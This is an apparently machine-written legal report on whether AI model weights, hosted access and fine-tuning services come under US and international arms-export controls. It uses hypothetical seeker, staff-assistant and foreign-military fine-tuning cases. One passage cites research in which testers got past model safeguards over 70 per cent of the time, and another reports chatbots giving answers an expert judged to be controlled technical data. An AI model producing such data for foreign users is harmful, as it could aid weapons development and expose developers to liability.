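# Whether AI model weights and fine-tuning services fall under arms-trade control regimes

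## Model weights, fine-tuning and the four control regimes

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission before sending certain things abroad or handing them to foreigners. Governments first wrote them for weapons. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the United States extended them to commercial sales during the Second World War, and today they also cover ordinary products with a military use. The rules are mostly designed for machines, drawings and expert advice. A trained AI model fits none of these categories neatly. It is a file of numbers that may help to aim a missile or draft a contract, and a government that wants to control where it goes has to decide which category it belongs to.

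Governments have not settled whether AI model weights and fine-tuning services fall under arms-trade controls. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, finds that the international standards are open to interpretation for AI models and that many states are unclear about how to apply them at home. Four regimes matter most. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods with military uses and less sensitive military items. The other two are the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on common control lists, and the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) of 2013.

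### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A current AI model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which sets how many layers of arithmetic the input passes through and how each layer feeds the next. It is usually short to describe and often public. The weights are the numbers that the calculation uses, billions of them in a large language model, and they hold what the model has learned.

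Training sets them. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds in a stretch of text with the next word hidden, lets the model guess, and scores the guess with a single figure, the loss *L*, which is high when the guess is bad. Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step the other way:

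*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. The guesses improve with training on an enormous amount of text. No one sets any of the numbers by hand or can tell what a single one is for by looking at it.

Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure, starting from weights that already work and using a smaller, deliberately chosen dataset. A company might train a general model further on labelled drone footage, or on the orders and reports that a military staff produces. The architecture stays the same, but the weights change, which changes what the model does well. Some methods instead leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small add-on file.

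A general model and a military fine-tune of it can therefore look the same to anyone who inspects only the file format. They differ in their training data and the reasons for choosing it, and SIPRI suggests that exporters use these as evidence when they classify their own models. Labelling and structuring data for a purpose leaves signs of that purpose, and many arms producers curate or commission their own data sets, which makes the link to a weapon easier to show. This method works less well for a general model that an army buys off the shelf.

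### Four ways to reach a foreign user

The simplest way to transfer a model is to copy the file containing its weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, fine-tune it further and copy it again, and the developer has no technical means of taking it back.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends questions or images over a network and gets answers. The provider can see the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. Most commercial use of the strongest models works this way because their developers keep them closed-weight, meaning the weights do not leave the company.

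A fine-tuning provider trains a model on the customer's data, which it may help prepare, and then either hands over the new weights or hosts them. The customer pays partly for a file and partly for skill, and export law treats the two differently.

The last route is public download, where the developer of an open-weight model posts the file on a website for anyone to take. The developer has no customer to check or end use to ask about.

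### How export control works

Most controls start from a list that describes items by their technical characteristics. An exporter whose product matches an entry applies for a licence. The licensing office weighs the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose, then refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions. The American list for civilian and dual-use goods is the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an export control classification number. Goods that fall under the regulations but match no entry are classed as EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

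End-use controls require a licence because of who will use an item or for what, even if no control list mentions it. The common international version, as SIPRI describes it, covers unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. US controls go further. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule on advanced chips for data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers chips and computing power but not access to a finished model. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on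 a single company by private notice, known as an is-informed letter.

The ITAR, by contrast, cover an article because of what it is and how its maker developed it. Under the State Department's *22 CFR Part 120*, which contains the regulations' definitions, the article's intended use after export does not by itself decide whether the ITAR apply. For example, a truck does not become a defense article because an army buys it, and a component designed for a missile is still a defense article if a museum buys it.

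Control lists also sort items into goods, software, technology and services. Goods are physical items. Software means programs, which Wassenaar-style lists control if they have their own entry or were "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technology is the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and these lists control it only to the extent that it is "required" to reach the controlled level of performance. Services are help, such as training or engineering work. According to SIPRI, a trained model could count as software or as technology, which matters because the legal tests differ.

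An export, in the ordinary sense, is a shipment or transmission out of the country, so emailing a file abroad counts. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, makes an exception for unclassified software and technology that stay under end-to-end encryption and that nobody deliberately stores in an arms-embargoed country. A laboratory can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights on a server in Ireland without exporting them. Running the model there is different, because the server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

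A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. Goods of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, and so do some foreign products with American content. For most destinations, BIS disregards foreign-made software if controlled American software makes up 25 per cent or less of its value. For a few embargoed countries, the threshold is 10 per cent. It is unclear how to calculate this share for a French fine-tune of an American model, whose value comes partly from the original training and partly from the fine-tuning. The ITAR's general rule has no such threshold, so a defense article stays under control after someone builds it into a larger product.

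When an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its own office, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to the person's home country. BIS and the State Department determine that country differently. Suppose an engineer was born a Chinese citizen, became a Canadian and now works in California on a visa. BIS considers only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so briefing her on controlled technology is an export to Canada. The State Department counts every country whose citizenship she has ever held, so briefing her on military technical data is an export to both Canada and China.

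BIS's deemed-export rule applies to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the form that machines execute. Model weights do not obviously belong to either form of code. Showing them to a foreign colleague is a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are closer to object code.

These controls generally do not cover information that is already public, since a licence cannot keep it secret. The EAR exempt "published" software and technology, and *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), counts posting on a public website as publishing. The ITAR exemption, for information "in the public domain", is narrower. The State Department's list of qualifying channels includes bookshops, subscriptions, libraries, patents and open conferences, but not the internet. The list also covers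 public release in any form, but only after the responsible government department has approved it.

### The four regimes

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The regulations apply to articles on the US Munitions List, which includes firearms, warships, targeting systems and military training equipment. They also cover technical data, meaning information needed to design, make, operate or repair those articles, together with software "directly related" to them. Finally, they cover defense services, which include helping foreign persons design, modify or use a defense article, and giving foreign forces military training. Almost every export needs DDTC's approval beforehand. A company that is unsure whether its product is on the list can ask DDTC, which consults the Defense and Commerce departments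 before ruling.

BIS administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin, except published material and items that another agency controls exclusively, such as those on the Munitions List. The weights of an American closed-weight model are therefore subject to the EAR, and the dispute is over whether exporting them requires a licence. So far, few controls require one. Cremean observes that controls on AI have concentrated on hardware and that the few on software are narrow. BIS added an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally withdrew it with the November 2026 rule.

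The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement between governments with a small secretariat in Vienna. It succeeded COCOM, the Cold War body through which 17 Western and allied states restricted sales to communist countries. Its members now include Russia and Ukraine, though not China, and they decide by consensus. They maintain a munitions list, with separate entries for software and technology, and a list of dual-use goods. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes it as voluntary, with no treaty behind it and no means of enforcement. Its rules bind companies only through national law, and governments differ in how strictly they implement them.

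The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) binds the states that have joined it. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it. The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, including tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, as well as ammunition, parts and components. Before allowing an export, a member state must assess the risk that the arms would contribute to serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The treaty has no category for software, technology or services, so it can cover a model only as part of a weapon.

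The table below shows which of the four routes each regime covers. "Covered" means that the transfer falls within the regime's rules, not that it always needs a licence or that an official would refuse one. The ITAR, Wassenaar and ATT rows assume a model that a company has fine-tuned for a weapon. The EAR row assumes a general closed-weight model or, in the last column, a general model that its developer releases, because a weapon's model would fall under the State Department's list instead of BIS's control. The marks are based only on the wording of the rules, and the following sections test them against cases.

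| Regime | Copied file | Hosted access | Fine-tuning service | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR | covered | arguable | covered | arguable |
| EAR | covered | arguable | arguable | not covered |
| Wassenaar (through national law) | covered | arguable | arguable | not covered |
| ATT | arguable | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Copied weight files are the easiest case. Weights may be software or information, but the ITAR definition of technical data covers both if they are closely enough connected to a weapon, and Wassenaar's munitions list has an entry for each.

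Hosted access is harder to classify because the weights file never moves. BIS says that technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or receives it in speech or writing. A user who gets only a model's answers sees neither, unless an answer contains controlled technology. But BIS also controls software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program, under the same entry as the program itself, and a login to a hosted model serves a similar purpose. Under the ITAR, one could also argue that whoever runs a weapons model for a foreign customer is assisting in the "use" of a defense article. The question became practical in June 2026, when a US order took two Anthropic models offline.

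The two American regimes treat fine-tuning services differently. The ITAR definition of a defense service fits the adaptation of a weapon's model for a foreign customer fairly well. The EAR mainly control items, though they also restrict some activities by Americans, such as helping with missiles or weapons of mass destruction. Fine-tuning is not in itself an item or one of these restricted activities, but it may involve transferring technology or delivering a file. Wassenaar's definition of technology includes "technical assistance", which leaves governments room to control fine-tuning.

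### What depends on the classification

The most obvious consequence is penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison under both American statutes. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes recent cases with fines large enough to matter to large companies. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows. Its compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test to machines it assembled in South Korea. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over unlicensed exports connected with a Chinese military university and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. Neither case involved model weights, but the first arose from a mistaken classification and the second partly concerned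 software.

A model's classification also determines who may work on it. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include students, researchers and business visitors among the foreign nationals whom the rule affects, and exempt only permanent residents, US citizens and protected persons such as refugees. The rule restricts a person's access only if the model's weights need a licence for that person's home country. In that case, an AI company that recruits worldwide must get licences for some of its engineers or keep them away from the weights. The restriction is tighter for a model on the Munitions List because the State Department also considers past citizenships, and the company must register with DDTC even if it furnishes a defense service only once.

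A classification mistake is hardest to correct after the weights have been published. Under the EAR, a company can release the weights of a general model without permission. If the model is a defense article, the safe course under the ITAR is to get government approval before release. The ITAR exemption for fundamental research does not cover company laboratories, only accredited universities in the United States. A developer who learns after release that its model belonged on the Munitions List can take down the web page but cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

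## A model trained for a weapon, and a general model that knows about weapons, under the ITAR

The ITAR apply to a model only if it has some connection with an article on the US Munitions List. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* has 21 categories, and its current entries on missiles, fire control and military electronics do not mention AI models or weights. Anyone classifying a weights file therefore has to find a listed article that the model belongs to and show that the connection is close enough. This is easy for a model inside a missile and harder for a model that helps staff officers write orders. A general chatbot that can answer many questions about missiles may have no such connection, although the ITAR may still cover some of its answers.

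### A vision model for a missile seeker

Suppose an American company fine-tunes a commercial vision model on infrared images of armoured vehicles so that a guided missile's seeker, the part that finds and tracks the target, can recognise them. Some of the images are classified, and the others are proprietary recordings that the missile's manufacturer made during test flights.

The missile falls under Category IV of the list, which expressly covers missiles, rockets, bombs and torpedoes. The category also covers seeker systems "specially designed" for those weapons, and this seeker, which the manufacturer built for one missile, meets that description. The weights have no entry of their own, but they fall under a paragraph near the end of the category that covers technical data "directly related" to the articles listed above it.

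A weights file could be either information or software, the two main kinds of technical data in eCFR's *Technical data*. The regulations' definition of software, which CustomsMobile reproduces, is open-ended and includes algorithms, application programs and "logic flow". Software is probably the better fit, because a weights file determines what the program that reads it does, even though it is not itself a program. The choice matters less under the ITAR than under BIS's deemed-export rule, because the ITAR control the release of both kinds to foreign persons.

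The definition does not explain "directly related", but a model that picks out a missile's target must qualify under any reasonable reading. Once the manufacturer has loaded the weights into the seeker, the meaning of the phrase hardly matters, because the regulations treat firmware as part of the component that contains it. Category XI, on military electronics, separately lists certain chips programmed for defense articles.

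Less obvious cases often turn on the phrase "specially designed". The State Department defined it in a 2013 rule in the Federal Register, as part of a wider export reform. Under eCFR's *Specially designed*, an item meets the test if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a list entry describes. A part or a piece of software also meets it simply by being for use in or with a defense article. Since that would cover almost every screw in a tank, the definition then releases five kinds of item:

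- items that DDTC has already ruled to be under the EAR;
- fasteners, springs, wire and similar small hardware;
- items with the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as something used in an unlisted product that is or was in production;
- items whose developer knew that they would serve both listed and unlisted products;
- items developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

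The commercial vision model qualifies for the general-purpose release before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version does not. The regulations define development to include modifying an existing design, and the company knew when it modified this one that the result would go into a missile. The release for equivalents of commercial products probably doesn't apply either, because it requires performance to match as well as form. Fine-tuning leaves most of the software's form (its design, logic flow and algorithms) unchanged, but the company did it specifically to improve the model's performance against armoured vehicles.

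The release for dual-purpose items is more likely to apply. The company could claim it if it had planned from the beginning to sell the same weights for, say, search-and-rescue cameras. It would need documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or concept papers, and an explanation written afterwards would not be enough. A developer cannot protect the general-purpose release by avoiding questions about its customers, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and the wilful avoidance of facts. It is unclear how much any release would help with the weights themselves, because the definition of technical data requires only that software be directly related to a defense article and does not mention the releases.

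The classified images provide a separate ground for control. Category IV lists any part, component, equipment or system that "is being developed using classified information". This entry has no "specially designed" test, so the releases do not apply to it. It would put the seeker on the list even if the rest of the hardware were commercial, and the weights would then be controlled as software for the seeker. An asterisk marks the entry as "significant military equipment", a class that warrants special export controls. The ordinary seeker entry has no asterisk, so using classified images also moves the seeker into this class. Whether the weights are themselves classified depends instead on the executive order on classification and the government's security guide for the programme.

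The manufacturer's proprietary images might be technical data because of their content, though not merely because they are secret. Recordings from the missile's own sensor could reveal the sensor's range and resolution. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a small law firm's reading of the rules, treats a dataset as possible technical data if it contains the performance specifications or targeting parameters of a listed system. On that reading, the company would be exporting technical data if it sent the images to a labelling firm abroad, even before any model existed.

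If the company stores its fine-tuning in a small add-on file, the commercial model on its own keeps its civilian status. Only the add-on, which contains everything the training took from the images, is directly related to the missile. If the company merges the two, the merged file probably takes the add-on's status. Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, a compliance page for researchers, states the general rule that a larger article comes under the ITAR once someone builds a listed article into it.

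### A language model for staff work

Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and AI products to the Defense Department, announced Defense Llama in November 2024. The company described it as a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy, for use only in controlled US government environments. Suppose all the doctrine was public, and officers use the model to look up procedures, compare plans and draft orders.

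A model trained on military doctrine plainly has a military purpose, but it is hard to match to a listed article. Doctrine that the responsible department has approved for public release is in the public domain, and training a model on it does not turn it into technical data. An order for moving a brigade is not information required to design or operate a particular weapon, and the weights are not for use in anything on the list. The ITAR therefore probably do not cover the weights. They would fall under the EAR instead, where BIS has rescinded its only entry written for weights. Giving a foreign army military training with the model could still be a defense service, whatever the status of the weights.

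An entry in Category IX, military training equipment, could change this conclusion. It covers software "that can be used to model or simulate" battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons. Because this wording depends on what the software can do, and a capable language model can simulate a battle on request, a literal reading would cover Defense Llama, ordinary Llama and many commercial war games. A narrower reading, limited to simulators in the ordinary sense, is more plausible because the entry stands under the heading "Simulators" and a note on training equipment in the same category excludes some combat games. But even the narrower reading would cover a model that a company fine-tuned specifically to run staff war games.

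Connecting the model to weapons would also change the answer. Category XI lists command and control systems specially designed to network or employ certain defense articles, including any that the list names outright, such as howitzers. If a contractor built the staff model into such a system to help assign targets to artillery batteries, the weights would be software directly related to a listed system, even if the weights and training data were unchanged.

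Category XI also directly names some software, including software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyses the electromagnetic spectrum and produces information from it. A language model fine-tuned to transcribe and summarise intercepted radio traffic would come close to this description, and might be covered even if it did not belong to a separate weapon or system. Switching the staff model from field manuals to intercepts could therefore matter more legally than replacing it with a larger model.

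The source of funding can also affect whether a model falls under the ITAR. Category XI includes developmental electronic equipment or systems that the Defense Department funds under contracts dated July 2015 or later. It excludes systems already in production and those that the contract identifies as meant for both civil and military use. A weights file alone probably does not count as an electronic system, since the regulations define a system as a combination of elements that operate together, but a model delivered with its servers and software might. In that case, whether the contract identifies the system as meant for both uses could determine which department licenses the export.

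### Purpose, performance and training data

Most of these cases depend on the developer's purpose, as shown in its records. Category XII, for example, has an entry for electro-optical target-detection systems "specially designed for a military end user". Two companies could build cameras around the same network, train it on the same photographs of lorries and tanks, and end up with nearly identical weights. If one worked only for an army and the other can prove that it also had border police and wildlife reserves in mind, this entry covers only the first company's system, unless the border police themselves count as military users. Examining the weights would not reveal the difference. A company that classifies its own product under this entry must rely on documents from the time of development, but the government may use later evidence when it rules on a request.

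Some entries describe performance and omit purpose. Category VIII, on aircraft, lists flight control systems for drones "with swarming capability". The drones must operate without human input, avoid each other, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment", or coordinate targeting if they are armed. A light show that follows a planned route does not meet the description. A swarm that surveys crops and replans its formation when the wind changes might, if "operational" covers weather. Its developer could not rely on the general-purpose release, because the entry does not use the term "specially designed". If a model gives the drones the listed capability, it is software directly related to a listed system, whatever the drones are for.

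Category XII has a similar entry for multispectral imaging systems that automatically classify or identify military targets. A commercial camera of this type might be off the list until someone adds a model that recognises tanks. The relevant performance is that of the camera and model together. A high score on a general vision benchmark would not bring the weights under either entry.

Training data changes the answer less often, mainly when the data are classified or are already technical data. For example, the answer would change if the staff model were trained on classified reports of how well a missile defeats a given type of armour instead of on public manuals. Friling Law suggests that weights may come under control if they "reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities". The firm also thinks DDTC looks at whether an AI product has a uniquely military purpose,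 is optimised for the battlefield, and is deeply integrated into the weapon. This fits the text of the regulations reasonably well, but the firm cites no rulings to support it.

Despite its name, Category XIII, materials and miscellaneous articles, covers only specific things, including military code-breaking software and software for making a platform harder to detect. A model fine-tuned to design low-observable aircraft shapes would fall there, since the entry on signature reduction explicitly covers design software. Category XXI is the catch-all. The director of the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy can place an article there if no other entry describes it, until the department amends the right category.

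### Asking the State Department for a ruling

A developer unsure whether the U.S. Munitions List covers a model can ask DDTC for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. Under eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*, developers can also use this procedure to ask for an article's removal from the list. Congress must receive at least 30 days' notice before any item is removed.

eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* sets out the steps. The developer submits Form DS-4076 electronically and does not have to register with DDTC first. DDTC considers the article's form, fit, function and performance, along with the applicant's information about its design, development and use, including specifications and brochures. It must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request. If there is no final ruling after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster handling. Appeals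 go to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who has 30 days to answer, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs.

The development history would probably be the most useful part of an application for a weights file, since form and fit mean little for a file that any suitable computer can read. The applicant could supply the training contract, a description of the dataset, and test results from before and after fine-tuning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* explains that the ruling identifies the agency in charge but does not authorize the export. A ruling that puts the model under the EAR is still useful because it is one of the grounds for release from "specially designed".

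Updates make rulings less useful for AI. The regulations treat a product in production as still in production after small improvements, but a new version that changes its basic performance or capability goes back into development. This rule is written for physical commodities, and it is uncertain how it would apply to a model retrained every month. A developer who fine-tunes a cleared staff model on intercepts would be unwise to rely on the earlier ruling. The procedure is also small. PolicyRisk's *State Dept. Asks Feedback on Export Product Reviews* (2026), a summary of an official notice, reports that the State Department estimates about 300 applicants, each spending four hours on the form.

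The legal commentary cites no public ruling on an AI model. Friling Law recommends the procedure for ambiguous AI products but names no case where it was used. The classifications of the seeker and staff models are therefore interpretations of the ITAR's text. The interpretation is strong for the seeker model but more open to challenge for the staff model.

### What general models already produce

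Companies that build general chatbots do not usually set out to make defense articles, but they train their models on a great deal of engineering text. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested whether the models' engineering knowledge amounts to technical data, and describe the work in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several kinds of defense article. An ITAR expert who had previously done commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC helped them assess the answers. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

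The researchers asked only straightforward questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. They have not published the categories they tested, to avoid giving others a guide. They call the result a proof of concept. No one tested the answers by building anything from them, and the article gives no figure for how often a model produced controlled material.

The missing accuracy check matters more for security than for the law. The definition of technical data covers information required to design or make a defense article, so a design with a wrong dimension might still qualify, as a human engineer's flawed blueprint might. The case is weaker for an answer that would never work, since no one needs it to make anything, and without a test of the answers it is hard to say how many were of this kind. The expert's judgement is also only one person's view of how DDTC would rule. Even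 so, all four developers' models gave answers that the expert judged to be controlled in response to plain questions, which suggests that the problem does not come from one company's carelessness.

### Whether the answers are already public

One objection is that the models learned from public text, so their answers must be public too. The ITAR do not control information in the public domain (eCFR, *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*). The definition of technical data also excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and general descriptions of what a defense article does. Together, these exclusions probably cover most of what a chatbot tells people about rockets.

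Just Security gives three reasons why the ITAR's exclusions for public information do not cover everything a model writes. A model can combine scattered facts, or extrapolate from them, into guidance that no source contains. Freely available text is outside the ITAR's public domain if it was not released through one of the listed channels. An answer written for one user is not a publication, even if anyone may use the model.

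The argument from combination is the strongest, because a new design has never been published. It is harder to apply when the model has only collected and arranged published facts. The ITAR's definition of the public domain does not address whether a compilation of public facts is itself public, and the answer probably depends on how much engineering the model added. The argument about channels is a sound reading of the text, but it leads to an awkward result, because information on a page that anyone in the world can read could still become technical data when a chatbot repeats it. The argument about individual answers shows only that a model cannot make information public by giving it to one person. Information already in the public domain stays there when a model repeats it in private.

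So the objection defeats many possible cases, but the ITAR still cover some answers. Finding them would require comparing each answer with the public literature, which would take a specialist hours.

### Whether the model itself is technical data

If a model can produce a controlled design on request, its weights might seem to contain the design already. The definition of a defense article partly supports this view. It includes technical data stored "in any physical form", along with models, mockups and "other items that reveal technical data". "Models" here means physical replicas, but a drive holding weights could be an item that reveals technical data when someone runs them. SIPRI describes weights as essentially the knowledge of a model, and Friling Law says a dataset's classification depends on its content, not its file type.

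There are good reasons to resist this conclusion for a general model. To be controlled, software has to be directly related to a defense article, and a model used mostly for emails and spreadsheets is not directly related to missiles. If the model works out a design from general physics while answering, no reader could have found that design in the weights file beforehand. Similarly, an engineer's knowledge of how to design a missile is not an article on the Munitions List, although the ITAR control what she tells foreigners and how she helps them.

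The comparison with an engineer fails when the model has memorised controlled documents. If a defense contractor trains a language model on restricted drawings and the model can reproduce them, sending the weights abroad looks much like sending the drawings. Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*, from the Canadian legal press, treats training as risky if the datasets contain controlled information that the model may repeat or combine for its users. Some companies don't train the model on their documents and instead have it search a document store when a user asks a question. Lexpert's *Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs* describes the same risk there, though in that arrangement the weights don't contain the controlled information, and the company must control the documents instead.

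*AI and Intellectual Property*, from the British barristers' chambers 3PB, similarly argues that under UK statutes a model is controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items. The word "convey" leaves unclear whether a general model is controlled, since such a model conveys this information only to someone who asks for it.

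The US government has so far acted as if general models were not defense articles. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter in June 2026 to require licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The EAR leave Munitions List items to the State Department, so the letter makes sense only if the models are outside that list. This is indirect evidence, and it does not bind DDTC. Still, if a general model became a defense article by giving one controlled answer, its developer would need State Department approval before most foreign employees could access the weights.

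The State Department could control a general model without broadening the definition of technical data. In a 2025 revision of the Munitions List (Federal Register, 2025), the department describes the list as articles and services that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. If it found that a model met this standard, it could place the model in Category XXI by name. It would consider the model's function and performance, and the controls that other countries apply to similar items. The developer's civilian purpose would not prevent listing. Comparable models from countries that do not restrict them would count against it.

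### Who exports an answer

If a user abroad asks an American model a question and receives technical data, someone has exported it. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items". The ITAR do not define "exporter", but their provisions assume a similar person, who carries out the export and must get approval for it. Just Security argues that the user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter, and that responsibility falls on the company that built the model and gave the user access.

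The argument works best for a closed-weight model that its developer also hosts, which is the only situation to which the Just Security article applies it. The company can screen users, filter answers or withdraw the model, so it has some control over what leaves the country, but much less over any single answer, which depends on what the user types. The article argues that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable without intending the export, and a user's trick would not automatically excuse it. It cites research in which professional testers got past models' defenses more than 70 per cent of the time. The developer would then be liable for failures that it knows will happen and cannot fully prevent.

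In other arrangements, control is split between companies. Suppose a software company in Texas builds an engineering assistant on another firm's model, and a customer in Brazil uses it. The software company chose the customer and the model's developer wrote the safeguards, so either might be the exporter. If a US citizen in Ohio gets the answer and emails it to Brazil, she is the exporter and the developer has exported nothing, because giving technical data to an American in the United States is not an export. The June 2026 letter put the licence duty on the developer, but it concerned the models and access to them under the EAR and did not address who exports a particular answer.

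A company that accepts responsibility has to separate lawful answers from unlawful ones as the model writes them. The same paragraph may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export when a South African reads it in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Blocking foreign internet addresses does not solve this, because the ITAR also cover foreign readers inside the United States, and users can lie about where they are and what passports they hold. Refusing every question that might touch a controlled subject would ruin the model for ordinary aerospace, electronics and materials work.

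Automated screening might help with part of the task. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested how well language models assign products to entries on the Commerce Department's list. Its paper *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* calls the preliminary results promising and recommends tests with more realistic inputs and a wider range of items. Screening a chatbot's answers would be harder, because the models tested worked from product descriptions and did not have to identify the reader or search the literature for earlier publication.

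The Just Security article proposes that the government set expectations by risk, strict for the most sensitive technologies and looser elsewhere, and that it consider what foreign models can already do. It names the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot as competitors without comparable restrictions. The argument is strong for information that those models supply equally well, but weaker for the most sensitive designs, where the government would want evidence about particular answers before it gave up control. When the article appeared, neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

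The problem is easier to manage inside an AI company, which can check an engineer's citizenships before giving her an account but cannot do so for an anonymous user of a public website. The internal models may be more dangerous, however, because staff often work with versions that are stronger than the public ones and lack their safeguards. Many of the staff are foreign nationals, so a controlled answer on an office screen can be a deemed export. Defense contractors and universities already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, restricted access, training and audits. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt these plans and log how employees use internal models.

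## Fine-tuning a model for a foreign military as a service

An AI company can help a foreign military without exporting a model. For example, an American company's engineers could log in to the customer's servers and use the customer's data to fine-tune a model already stored there, or they could teach the customer's staff to do it. No weights cross the American border in either case, so a government that wants to regulate this help has to control the service itself.

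The ITAR control "defense services" for almost any foreign customer, while the EAR restrict what Americans may do for a short list of customers and purposes. The law can therefore treat contracts very differently even when the engineers' work is much the same. For example, an allied air force might want its targeting model to recognise a new missile launcher, an allied defence ministry might want an assistant that drafts letters and minutes, and a company in Shenzhen might want a model that summarises reports for Chinese military intelligence.

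### An allied air force's targeting model

Under eCFR's *Defense service*, work is a defense service if it falls under any one of three limbs:

- assistance to foreign persons, including training, in the design, development, modification, testing, operation or use of defense articles, among other activities;
- furnishing technical data to foreign persons;
- military training of foreign units and forces, including informal instruction and military advice.

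Performing a defense service for a foreign person is an export even when the work is done inside the United States, according to a University of Montana export glossary.

The air force's contract falls under the first part of the definition. The air force's model is software for a type of fire-control system that the Munitions List covers, and fine-tuning modifies that software. The definition does not require the article to be American, so it applies even though the air force built the model itself. It would also apply if the company trained the air force's staff to do the fine-tuning, because assistance expressly includes training.

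The second limb also applies if the engineers furnish technical data. Infrared recordings of the launcher from an American missile programme would probably qualify, and an explanation of how an American seeker ignores decoys might too. If the air force supplies every image and the engineers contribute only standard machine learning, they may furnish no technical data, since the term excludes principles commonly taught in universities. They would still be helping to modify a defense article.

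Using only published methods and an open-weight base model keeps the company outside the second limb, but the definition has no public-domain exclusion for assistance or military training. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that training or aiding a foreign military unit can be a defense service even if the information is already public. The State Department once proposed limiting the first limb to assistance that uses non-public data, but the current text has no such limit.

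Using an open-weight base model therefore changes little, because the air force could have downloaded that general vision model itself and is paying the company to turn it into one that finds launchers. The company has a better argument if its engineers only explain how to fine-tune image classifiers in general, before anyone has chosen a weapon that will use the resulting model, because there is then no defense article to assist with. That argument would be hard to make if the engineers were choosing training images of launchers.

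### An allied ministry's office assistant

The ministry's assistant does not involve a weapon, so there is no defense article to modify, and letters and minutes rarely contain technical data. The remaining question is whether the service counts as military training, which the definition describes broadly, including instruction through "publications and media of all kinds".

Teaching civil servants to use a drafting tool is not military training in any ordinary sense. But suppose the contract expands, and the company fine-tunes the assistant on lessons written by retired American officers so that foreign staff officers can ask it how to plan a river crossing. The company would then arguably be giving military instruction, with the model as the medium instead of a human instructor. It would not matter much that the lessons came from public field manuals.

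The State Department (2024) proposed to rewrite this part of the rules. The proposal would have dropped the provision on technical data as redundant and moved military training to the Munitions List, under new entries for military and intelligence assistance that apply even without a connection to a defense article. Military assistance would cover planning, leading or evaluating a foreign force's operations, including logistics. The department also explained that training includes supplying tools that a foreign person uses to conduct its own training, a description that fits a model fine-tuned as a tutor fairly well.

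The proposed exceptions would have exempted most of what the ministry wants. They covered translation, scheduling and administrative services, and teaching limited to general science or engineering. Another exception, for ordinary business IT, appears only under intelligence assistance. This seems odd, since a drafting tool for a foreign intelligence agency would have a clearer exception than one for an army headquarters. It may be because the entry for military assistance is already narrower and would not cover ordinary IT.

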